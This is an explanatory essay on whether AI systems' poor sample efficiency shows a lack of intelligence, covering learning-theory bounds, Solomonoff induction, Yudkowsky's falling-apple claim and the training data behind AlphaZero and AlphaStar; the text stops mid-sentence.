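# Sample Efficiency, General Intelligence and the Idea of a Human-Level Threshold

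## What sample efficiency means and why it is confused with intelligence

Sample efficiency is a machine-learning term for how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People do far better than AI systems by this measure. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting text, and the biggest train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Samuel Knoche (2026) gives these figures, which differ by a factor of at least a hundred thousand, in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the factor closer to a million.

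Many people conclude from the gap that a system needing so much practice can't really be intelligent, however much it can eventually do. Whether that follows depends on what counts as a sample, what the learner knew at the start, and above all what we mean by intelligence.

### Samples, priors and starting points

A sample is one unit of experience that a learner receives: a word, a game, an action in some environment, a solved example. The total depends on the unit chosen, so a driver's experience can be counted in hours, miles or camera frames with very different results. Repetition also complicates the count. Knoche reports that up to four passes over the same text improve a language model's predictions on new text almost as much as four times the amount of fresh text would. A developer could therefore get nearly the same result from a quarter of the samples, with about the same computation.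 Developers mostly haven't done this because fresh text has been plentiful, so some of the trillions of tokens used to train language models reflect the abundance of text rather than a limit on learning.

A prior is what a learner favours or assumes before it sees any data. It may come from evolution, a designer or earlier learning. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) give an example from intelligence tests in *Universal Intelligence*. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The four numbers fit the polynomial and "add 2" equally well. Test-takers choose 10 because they already preferred simple rules before reading the question.

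Sample efficiency runs from a starting point to a level of performance, and starting points differ so much that it helps to have three names:

- Training efficiency is sample efficiency from a blank or random start, as when a new language model reads its first token.
- Marginal efficiency is the sample efficiency of an already trained system that trains further to gain one more skill.
- In-task efficiency is the sample efficiency of a trained system that adapts while doing a task, with its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) unchanged.

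A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours shows good marginal efficiency, but has already spent about sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances. Anyone who compares those hours with all the data behind a self-driving system is comparing a marginal figure with something much closer to a training figure. Nobody has a training figure for a human being, since even a newborn starts with whatever evolution supplied. Marginal and in-task efficiency are also harder to separate in a brain, which changes physically as it works, than in a neural network whose weights are frozen.

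A model has no single sample efficiency, because the same network can learn very inefficiently in training and efficiently within a task. Knoche observes that a leading language model will often pick up a notation it has never met from a single example. Its in-task efficiency there is close to a person's, even though its training efficiency was very poor.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), which Knoche describes, shows that it can be hard to define a learner's starting point. Before giving a language model any text, they trained it on about 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple local rules. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence. It then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from random weights. It also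 did better than a model that had first been trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. It is unclear whether the automata should count as samples of language, since they contain no words. If they are left out, the model looks like a faster learner, even though the learning method is the same and only the prior has changed.

### How a prior takes the place of data

Computational learning theory makes the trade exact in a simple case. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is true. It sees m samples, drawn independently at random from the same source, and returns any rule in H that agrees with all of them. A rule's error is its chance of being wrong about a new sample. How large must m be for the returned rule to have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ?

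Take a bad rule, one whose error is ε or more. It gets any one sample right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives all m samples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Require that to be no more than δ, solve for m, and the result is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

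*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives the bound in this form. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) stress that it holds for any learner that returns a rule consistent with its data, regardless of how cleverly the learner chooses among the consistent rules.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05, so that the learner should be right on at least 95% of new cases and should reach that standard at least 95% of the time. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, ln|H| is about 69.3 and the bound is about 1,450 samples. With 2¹⁰ candidates, ln|H| is about 6.9 and the bound is about 200 samples. Measured by sample count alone, the second learner is about seven times as efficient, but only because it starts with fewer candidate rules. Both learners use the same method, which is to discard the rules that the data contradict and keep any one that remains.

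*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) measures the capacity of a rule set in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of its size. In the example, the two sets have capacities of 100 and 10 bits, and each bit requires about 14 samples. A prior that narrows the rule set can therefore replace about 14 samples for each bit of capacity it removes.

If the true rule lies outside the small set, the learner with 2¹⁰ candidates may have none that fits, and more data won't help. When a learner can't assume that its set contains a perfect rule and aims only to come within ε of the best one there, the lecture notes give a larger requirement, (2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ). That is roughly 58,400 samples for the larger set and 8,500 for the smaller. Assuming that the answer is in H therefore saves the learner with the larger set tens of thousands of samples.

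A prior can also favor some rules without excluding any. Suppose the learner gives each rule h a weight p(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and always returns the heaviest rule that fits the samples. The same derivation then holds with ln(1/p(h)) in place of ln|H|, where h is the true rule. If that rule happens to have a weight of 1 in 1,024, about 200 samples are again enough, even though all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates remain possible. A preference for simplicity helps the person who answers 10 in roughly the same way.

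The bound gives a number of samples that is enough, but a learner may need fewer. It is far too crude to predict how much text a language model needs. It also applies only to a learner that takes samples as they come. If a learner can choose its questions and always find one that rules out half the remaining candidates, it needs only 100 answers to single out one rule among 2¹⁰⁰. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers whether children owe their whole advantage to choosing what to learn about in this way. The effect is large enough in theory, but the essay questions this explanation because what children actually choose to look at doesn't seem very informative.

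### Why quick learning and intelligence get mixed up

Among people, knowing a lot is decent evidence of learning fast. Schoolchildren in one country get roughly similar lessons, so someone who knows much more than others at twenty has probably learned more from each lesson. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on this. Legg and Hutter call them static tests because they measure what a person can do now, and measure the ability to learn only indirectly. They point out that the inference fails for someone who learns well but had little schooling. It also fails for a machine, because developers can give it thousands of lifetimes of text, so it can become highly skilled even if it learns slowly.

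People who defined human intelligence seldom had to choose between how quickly someone learns and how much they can do. Some of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected are about learning, such as Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity", and others are about dealing effectively with one's surroundings. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts faster but the adult can do more, so the answer depends on the definition.

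Their own informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and picks actions. The formal version is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. To score high, an agent must do well in most simple environments and decently in many complicated ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple agent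 that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

The formula rewards fast learning to a degree. Legg and Hutter argue that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it in the very long run may only require trying everything. They conclude that intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows, but their formula has no general penalty for slowness. Time matters only through how each environment gives rewards. In one of their examples, the agent has two actions and earns a reward whenever it switches from one to the other, and the reward halves with every cycle. An agent that earned nothing for the first ten cycles could collect less than 1% of the available reward. If an environment instead gave its whole reward on success, however late, a slow learner would lose nothing.

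The sum doesn't take into account what happened to the agent before the first cycle. Learning during the test counts, whether or not it alters the agent's weights, but there is no penalty for the amount of data the agent learned from beforehand, be it ten examples or ten trillion. Legg and Hutter accept this openly when they discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. They write, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient." They care that it works across a huge range of problems.

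The definition is an ideal and not a usable test, because nobody can compute K exactly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends on which universal computer one uses to measure program length, and that simple environments dominate it. Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Still, the definition shows that one can define general intelligence precisely without counting how much training an agent needs.

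Other definitions treat efficiency as the essence of intelligence. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and Patel offers sample efficiency as "one definition of intelligence". *Creating Intelligence* (2026) dismisses accumulated knowledge as a poor proxy for intelligence.

### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the case against inferring a lack of intelligence from a need for data is short.

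1. Current algorithms need many more samples than people do to reach comparable skill.
2. Intelligence is what a system can do across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. (This is the step a critic will deny.)
3. Training on very many samples may be one route to that ability.
4. So a system's need for many samples does not prove that it lacks intelligence.

Someone who defines intelligence as learning from little data will reject step 2 and therefore the conclusion. That position is consistent, but it means that calling a system unintelligent no longer implies there is any particular task the system can't do. A person worried about their job, or about a dangerous machine, would still need to ask what the system can do.

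Step 3 is an empirical question. Almost by definition, nobody can supply samples of an unfamiliar task in advance. A vast stock of trained skills therefore satisfies step 2 only if it carries over to new problems, or if the long training has produced a system that learns new tasks quickly. In the second case, poor training efficiency has produced good in-task efficiency, and the system may have some of the fast learning the critic cares about. Despite his definition, Patel accepts a good part of step 3. He grants that developers can train for common office tasks at absurd expense and spread the cost over billions of sessions, but he doubts that this approach extends far into jobs that involve problems unlike anything in the training data.

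Even if needing many samples doesn't prove a lack of intelligence, it could still be evidence that current algorithms are missing something.

### Three readings of the same gap

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks they are. He expects someone to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm far more powerful than anything behind today's language models. His evidence is the human brain. Its design fits into a rather small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI that could found and run a large company without human help, will need about one consumer gaming graphics chip, even for training from scratch. He bases that figure mainly on his view of how much computing the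 brain does, and says in a comment under Knoche's essay that sample efficiency plays only a secondary part in it.

Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the same gap that AGI is far off, because nobody knows how to close it. Knoche first called the two views nearly opposite. Byrnes objected that they were quite compatible, and Knoche reworded the passage to say that both writers believe something fundamental is missing but differ over what this means for risk and timing. Byrnes's objection is more convincing than Knoche's first wording, because a missing idea could turn up next year or in fifty years, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. Byrnes loosely estimates that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

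Knoche rejects the premise that the two of them share. He argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. These compare people with evolved brains and years of experience to networks that start from random weights, children who see, hear and touch what words refer to with models that get only text, and large brains with networks small enough to fit in a car. He attributes the rest of the gap to known techniques, such as practising inside a learned model of the world, that developers have yet to combine at scale. Most of these techniques use more computation to reduce the number of samples needed, so he sees no reason to expect AGI on a gaming chip.

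The point about starting points is right, as the bound shows, but "most" is harder to support. Knoche lists causes that could each be large but doesn't measure their shares, so together they may not be sufficient. Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison, in which a general-purpose learning algorithm gets the equivalent of eighteen years of varied experience in games, videos and books, and then thirty hours at the wheel. He says no algorithm known today would then drive like a person. Knoche replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could do so with about two years of real driving experience, but nobody has run either test.

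Patel's objection is about marginal efficiency, or how efficiently a trained model learns something new, so humans' head start does less to answer it. Reading trillions of tokens may merely make up for evolution and childhood, but Patel points out that after all that reading, a model still needs worked examples from hundreds of experts to gain one more skill, whereas an educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors.

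## A falling apple: how much could an ideal reasoner learn from a few observations?

If a prior can take the place of data, a learner with a good enough prior and unlimited time to think might need hardly any data. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second toward Earth. They stop after about seven weeks, when they have sent a grid of roughly four million bits, and the next grid comes ten years later. The people in the story, whose average IQ is 140 on our scale, study each grid for the whole decade. They work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. They have to make a major correction to their physics after the third grid, but from the fifth onward the pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

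Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of evidence. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. It might not prefer the theory to Newton's, but the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

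So the claim is that general relativity would be on the list, not that the reasoner would have established it. Getting it onto the list needs no data, since a program that writes out every possible equation in order of length will eventually reach Einstein's. For the claim to have any content, the frames must make the theory more worth considering than it was before, and Yudkowsky doesn't say by how much. Some readers took him to mean that the reasoner would find the theory fairly likely. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the more modest claim that one or two frames would yield only something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration.

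### The ideal behind the claim

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats all data as a string of bits. A hypothesis is any program that gives a probability for the next bit, given the bits so far. Before any data arrive, a hypothesis μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest program. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights environments the same way. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that 2^(−n) is the chance of typing a particular n-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit.

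When a bit arrives, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that bit. It then predicts the next bit by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

Suppose only three programs exist. Program A is 3 bits long and prints 1 forever. Program B is 5 bits long and alternates between 1 and 0. Program C is 8 bits long and prints four 1s, then 0 forever. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, or about 78%, 20% and 2% after scaling them to add up to 1. The first bit we observe is a 1, which changes nothing because all three programs start with 1. The second bit is also a 1, which eliminates B and leaves A at 97% and C at 3%. A third and a fourth 1 change nothing, because A and C don't differ until the fifth bit. Until then, C is in the position Yudkowsky gives general relativity, under consideration but much less probable than a simpler rival.

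With every program allowed, the method still comes with a guarantee. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result as

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] < (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here μ is the process that produces the data, μₜ is the true probability that bit t is a 0 given the bits before it, and ξₜ is the probability that Solomonoff's method assigns to the same event. E is the average over all the sequences that μ might produce, and the sum runs over infinitely many bits. The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. Strictly, there is also a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. In the small example, if C is the true program, the method is slightly wrong on the second bit and badly wrong on the fifth. Its total squared error is 0.98, which is below the bound of 2.77.

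The proof starts from the fact that the method's average includes the true process with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). The method therefore gives any sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the method's is at most K(μ) × ln 2. This logarithm is a sum of one term per bit, and on average each term is at least twice the squared gap at that bit. The sum of the squared gaps is therefore, on average, at most half of K(μ) × ln 2.

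A commenter on LessWrong reports that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at only about 500 bits. For a process that simple, the method's total error would be at most about 173, so on average it would miss the true probability by a half or more on fewer than 700 bits. One uncompressed webcam frame of modest size holds over seven million bits. These numbers make the apple claim look reasonable.

But the bound is about predictions, and a learner can predict well without the true theory. After four 1s, A and C have predicted equally well, though one of them is false. A learner that saw only falling apples could always satisfy the bound by assuming constant acceleration. The bound also limits only the total error, so the learner may make its worst mistake at any time, as the fifth bit shows.

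Nobody can run the method, either. Finding the weighted average would require knowing which programs produce the data seen so far. Some programs run on without printing anything, and no general procedure can tell whether such a program will ever print the right bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a proof that no other way of calculating the method's probabilities would work. Suppose a computer could calculate them. We could then write a program that, at each step, prints whichever bit the method gives the lower probability. The method would give the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), which shrinks toward zero. But the program that prints the sequence has some fixed positive weight, and the probability can't fall below that weight. This is a contradiction, so no computer can calculate the method's probabilities.

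A computer can approximate the method by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes another approach, which is to limit the search time and use the shortest program found in that time.

### What three frames can show

If a webcam records 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, an apple released at the first frame will have fallen about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. It falls about 11 pixels farther in the second interval than in the first, and that difference gives its acceleration, in pixels per frame per frame, to within roughly ten percent. To convert this to ordinary units, the reasoner would have to know the apple's size and the camera's frame rate.

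Three frames are also too few to test Galileo's law that a falling body's acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly. A fourth frame could contradict the law. Two frames give only a speed, unless blur in the pictures reveals more, so even the modest summary of Yudkowsky's claim seems a little too strong.

In Newton's theory, the pull on the apple grows slightly as it nears the Earth's centre. Over this drop, that adds about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres to the fall, which is a quarter of the width of a hydrogen atom and one forty-millionth of a pixel. Air resistance changes the apple's position by tens of thousands of times as much. If we fit Newton's theory and general relativity to the acceleration the camera measured, their predictions differ by less than 10⁻¹⁹ metres, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Constant acceleration,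 Newtonian gravity and general relativity therefore predict the same pixels. Three frames don't change how the prior ranked them, just as the third and fourth 1s didn't change the ranking of A and C.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist titotal reached a similar conclusion by asking whether a webcam could detect the gravitational attraction between two apples. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. By titotal's calculation, the apples would move the width of an atom in ten seconds. This distance is about ten times too small because titotal did not divide the force by the mass, but a webcam could not detect a movement of a nanometre either.

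A video of two falling apples seems to count against Newton's theory of gravity, because the apples fall side by side at the same rate and not toward each other. To explain this by masses attracting each other, the reasoner must assume an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. titotal points out that a camera on an accelerating spaceship would explain the video without such a body, as would a force that the ground exerts on everything. Einstein started from the fact that nobody in a closed cabin can tell steady acceleration from gravity, so a reasoner who took the spaceship explanation seriously would have one of the ideas behind general relativity, but no evidence that it was worth pursuing.

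titotal also supplied a picture of an apple and one of some grass for readers to study, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

### Replies on behalf of the superintelligence

Several commenters under titotal's post defended Yudkowsky, and the best of them challenged the prior. This commenter argued that if Newton and Einstein predict the same pixels, the frames give no reason to prefer Newton, and it isn't obvious that Newton's theory is simpler. titotal had said that it takes fewer lines of code to simulate. But Solomonoff's weights don't measure ease of simulation, since a short program counts as simple even if it takes a very long time to run. Einstein's field equation fits on one line for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces.

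titotal conceded that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, such as Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and the evidence on the speed of light. A reasoner with three pictures doesn't know these things. The commenter accepted that this matters, and declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

Another reply was that an apple is evidence about more than falling, because apples depend on chemistry and chemistry depends on atoms, which might not be possible in a purely Newtonian world. A reasoner that searched for simple laws capable of producing apples could arrive at modern physics without measuring any motion. This argument is more promising than the one from the fall itself, and closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind with the blade of grass. The point about computer graphics partly answers it, since a picture of an apple doesn't prove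 that apples exist. Defenders responded that whoever made the graphics must live in some world and have got the idea of an apple from somewhere.

A commenter discussing AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff induction, raised a different complication, which I find more serious for Yudkowsky. To predict pixels, a program must specify, as well as the laws, that there is a planet with a camera on it, where the camera points, and how light becomes numbers. These "bridge rules" probably take far more bits than the laws do, and the prior penalises every bit equally. The commenter guessed that such an agent would mostly favour worlds with more complicated laws than Newton's and a simpler connection to the picture. Others thought that a megabyte of bridge rules might be enough and that the video could contain enough data to outweigh the penalty, but nobody has done the calculation.

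The raw number of bits in the video doesn't determine how much a reasoner could learn about gravity from it. As Yudkowsky correctly notes, one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit unconnected to a quantity carries no information about it. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on. Three frames of an apple contain millions of bits about its skin and the light on it, but practically none about whether gravity weakens with distance.

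Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of a Solomonoff reasoner, because such a reasoner considers every computable theory from the start. If a reasoner has only a finite shortlist of theories, whether general relativity is on it depends almost entirely on the prior.

### How much thinking can make up for

The computer scientist who posts as OneManyNone argues in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) that even if the three frames contained enough information, a superintelligence starting with no knowledge couldn't extract it. OneManyNone uses "maximum inference" to mean everything that follows from a given set of data. For example, if you know only that someone has three siblings, the first male and the second female, you can't work out the sex of the third, however intelligent you are. A real reasoner won't reach even this maximum, because drawing conclusions takes work.

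The post is right that some answers are in the data but take too much computation to find. Its example is the shortest route through a few hundred cities, where the map contains the answer but trying every route would outlast the universe. The example doesn't illustrate the point well, because people have used better algorithms to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, by ruling out huge families of routes at once.

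People avoid repeating long computations by reusing earlier results. A child who has memorised the multiplication table doesn't need to multiply by repeated addition. OneManyNone concludes that intelligence is mostly a stock of such abstractions and that a superintelligence with no knowledge is impossible. Giving it a perfect prior wouldn't answer this objection, since a prior is also knowledge and has to come from somewhere.

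Commenters under the post asked what "slow" meant. One observed that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, which would limit the knowledge people can inherit, so perhaps a small prior is enough for fast learning. OneManyNone found the figure surprising, but replied that turning DNA into a person takes a lot of machinery that isn't written in the DNA. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence needn't pick the right theory, because it could keep millions of candidates and act on their weighted average. That would let it act sensibly before it understood gravity, but it would still have to generate and update each candidate, and averaging wouldn't help it distinguish between theories that the data support equally.

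A simpler problem with using the story of the flickering stars as evidence for Yudkowsky's claim is that its physicists begin with calculus, cryptography and centuries of science, and have spent their lives in a world full of objects. An early commenter under *That Alien Message* made roughly this objection. The story is about marginal efficiency, whereas a new mind that has seen only three frames would need extraordinary training efficiency.

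### Kepler and Einstein

The history of astronomy is a better test of what reasoning can do with scarce data. In 1596 Johannes Kepler tried to derive the structure of the solar system from geometry. There were six known planets and exactly five regular solids, so he nested one solid in each of the five gaps between the planets' spheres and found that the spacing came out roughly right. The theory was simple and beautiful, but it was wrong, and the solar system has more than six planets.

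A few years later Kepler got access to the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had measured the planets' positions for decades with the naked eye, typically to within a couple of arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Kepler built an orbit for Mars out of circles and found that it missed some of Tycho's positions by eight arcminutes. Older tables were off by ten or more, so he would never have seen the discrepancy with those. He trusted Tycho, gave up the circle, and after years of calculation by hand arrived at the ellipse, which he published in 1609.

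In 1801 the asteroid Ceres disappeared behind the Sun after astronomers had followed it for about six weeks. Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated its orbit from three of their observations, and astronomers found Ceres again near where he had predicted. This is about as close as anyone has come to Yudkowsky's three frames. Gauss needed so few observations because he already knew from Kepler's laws and Newton's theory of gravity that the orbit would be an ellipse, and only had to work out which one. Kepler had needed Tycho's long record of observations to discover that planets move in ellipses.

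People often cite Einstein as someone who found the laws of nature by thought alone, and a commenter under titotal's post notes that he was confident in general relativity before experiments confirmed it. But he had a good deal of data:

- Maxwell's equations, with half a century of experiments behind them, and the failure of every attempt to detect a change in the speed of light
- Loránd Eötvös's measurements showing that different materials fall at the same rate, to better than one part in ten million
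- two centuries of planetary observations that Newton's theory fitted almost perfectly
- a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain

titotal gives the drift as 38 arcseconds a century, which was the first estimate, from 1859. By Einstein's time it was 43.

Even with all this, Einstein made mistakes. In 1911 he predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by about 0.85 arcseconds, half the correct amount. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann, who had introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces, published a theory of gravity that gave a drift for Mercury of only 18 arcseconds. The final theory of November 1915 gave the observed 43. Einstein therefore had one striking confirmation four years before the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight and found it close to his new prediction of 1.75 arcseconds.

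Gunnar Nordström's 1913 theory of gravity makes it even clearer what the data contributed. It agreed with special relativity, let all materials fall at the same rate, and was mathematically simpler than Einstein's. But it predicted that the Sun doesn't bend light at all and that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly in the wrong direction. A brilliant reasoner who knew only special relativity and the equal rate of fall could well have chosen this theory.

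### Knowledge of the world from first principles alone

It's hard to find a case of anyone learning how the world works without observing it. Euclid's geometry was the best candidate for two thousand years, because it seemed to give certain knowledge of physical space by proof. Mathematicians then showed that other geometries were just as consistent, and the eclipse measurements of 1919 favoured one of those. Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron looks more impressive, because he derived it from an equation in 1931, a year before anyone identified the particle. But he had built the equation from quantum mechanics and special relativity, so he was drawing out the consequences of other people's experiments.

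A reasoner can work out much more without outside data in mathematics or a board game than in physics, because the axioms or rules are given in full, while physicists have to discover the laws of nature.

Reasoning can extract whatever the data and the prior already contain. Computation can replace samples when it extracts more from each one, but it can't distinguish between theories that predict the same observations. With a modern computer, Kepler might have found the ellipse in an afternoon, perhaps from a small part of Tycho's record. But if he had only had the older tables, he would have had little reason to abandon circular orbits, even with the computer.

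## Go, chess and StarCraft: superhuman play after millions of games

The rules of a board game fit on a page or two. In principle they determine the best move in every position, though Go has too many continuations for anyone to try them all. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented two programs that learned from the rules alone. AlphaGo Zero plays Go, while AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both became stronger than any human player through self-play, which meant playing millions of games against copies of themselves.

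### How a program learns from playing itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero's method. A neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program searches ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step the simulation takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

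Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, T is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds that value to the averages for all the moves that led there.

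Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and 80 simulations have tried it, with an average value of 0.1. The network gave move B a probability of only 0.1, and 4 simulations have tried it, with an average value of 0.4. A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. B scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.6, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the search will end up trying it more often than A, even though the network initially gave A the higher probability.

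The program then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. After the game, it trains the network on the positions that came up, by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's forecast of it, π is the share of simulations that tried each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at forecasting the winner, and the second shrinks as its probabilities get closer to the search's shares. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.

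The search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, so the network learns to pick immediately the moves that took the search 1,600 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The rules of the game determine each result, which keeps the network's forecasts tied to who actually wins.

By the end of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing its most probable move without any search, was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015.

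### How many games it took

AlphaGo Zero had two training runs, the second with a larger network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the training figures for AlphaZero.

| Program | Games of self-play | Training time | Result in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol |
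| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against the chess program Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against the shogi program Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero's first run |

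The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games. On a single chip, the nine hours of chess training would have taken about five years.

A person who played ten games of chess a day for twenty years would play 73,000 games, which is probably a generous estimate for a grandmaster. AlphaZero played 600 times as many. That ratio is a little misleading, because AlphaZero must have reached grandmaster level well before the end of its training. If it played at a steady rate, it overtook Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human, after roughly 19 million games. But even a tenth of AlphaZero's total would be 60 times as many games as the grandmaster played.

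A grandmaster also learns from other people's games. Silver and his co-authors on the Go paper point out that people built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years and millions of games, and condensed it into proverbs and books. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of this knowledge, including standard corner sequences that professionals play, and then came to prefer some variations that professionals hadn't known. Its 4.9 million games seem less excessive when compared with the whole history of Go. A student who reads a book of Go proverbs benefits from many earlier games that aren't included in a count of the student's own.

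The programs had some prior knowledge too. DeepMind supplied the exact rules and a network whose structure matched the grid of the board. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so each position could stand for eight. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry, because chess lacks it. Assuming a steady rate of play, AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaZero needed about 5 million. Symmetry may explain part of that difference, but AlphaZero also ran half as many simulations per move.

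Better methods also reduced the number of games needed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that the earlier AlphaGo had trained on 30 million games, about twelve times as many as AlphaGo Zero needed to overtake it. The earlier program had also studied human games. This supports Byrnes's view that a better algorithm can reduce the data needed by a lot, though a factor of twelve is much smaller than the gap of a hundred thousand or more in language.

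### StarCraft: human games first, then thousands of years of practice

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's program for it, AlphaStar, couldn't make much progress by learning from the rules alone, because a new strategy may bring a benefit only after thousands of correct actions in a row, and random play will almost never find one.

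Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, began by training AlphaStar to imitate people, using recordings of 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. At about ten minutes a game, that is roughly 18 years of play. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. Self-play then took it above 99.8%, into Grandmaster, the game's top league. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while a version without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent.

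The paper doesn't say how much self-play this involved, but Knoche worked out an estimate from its figures:

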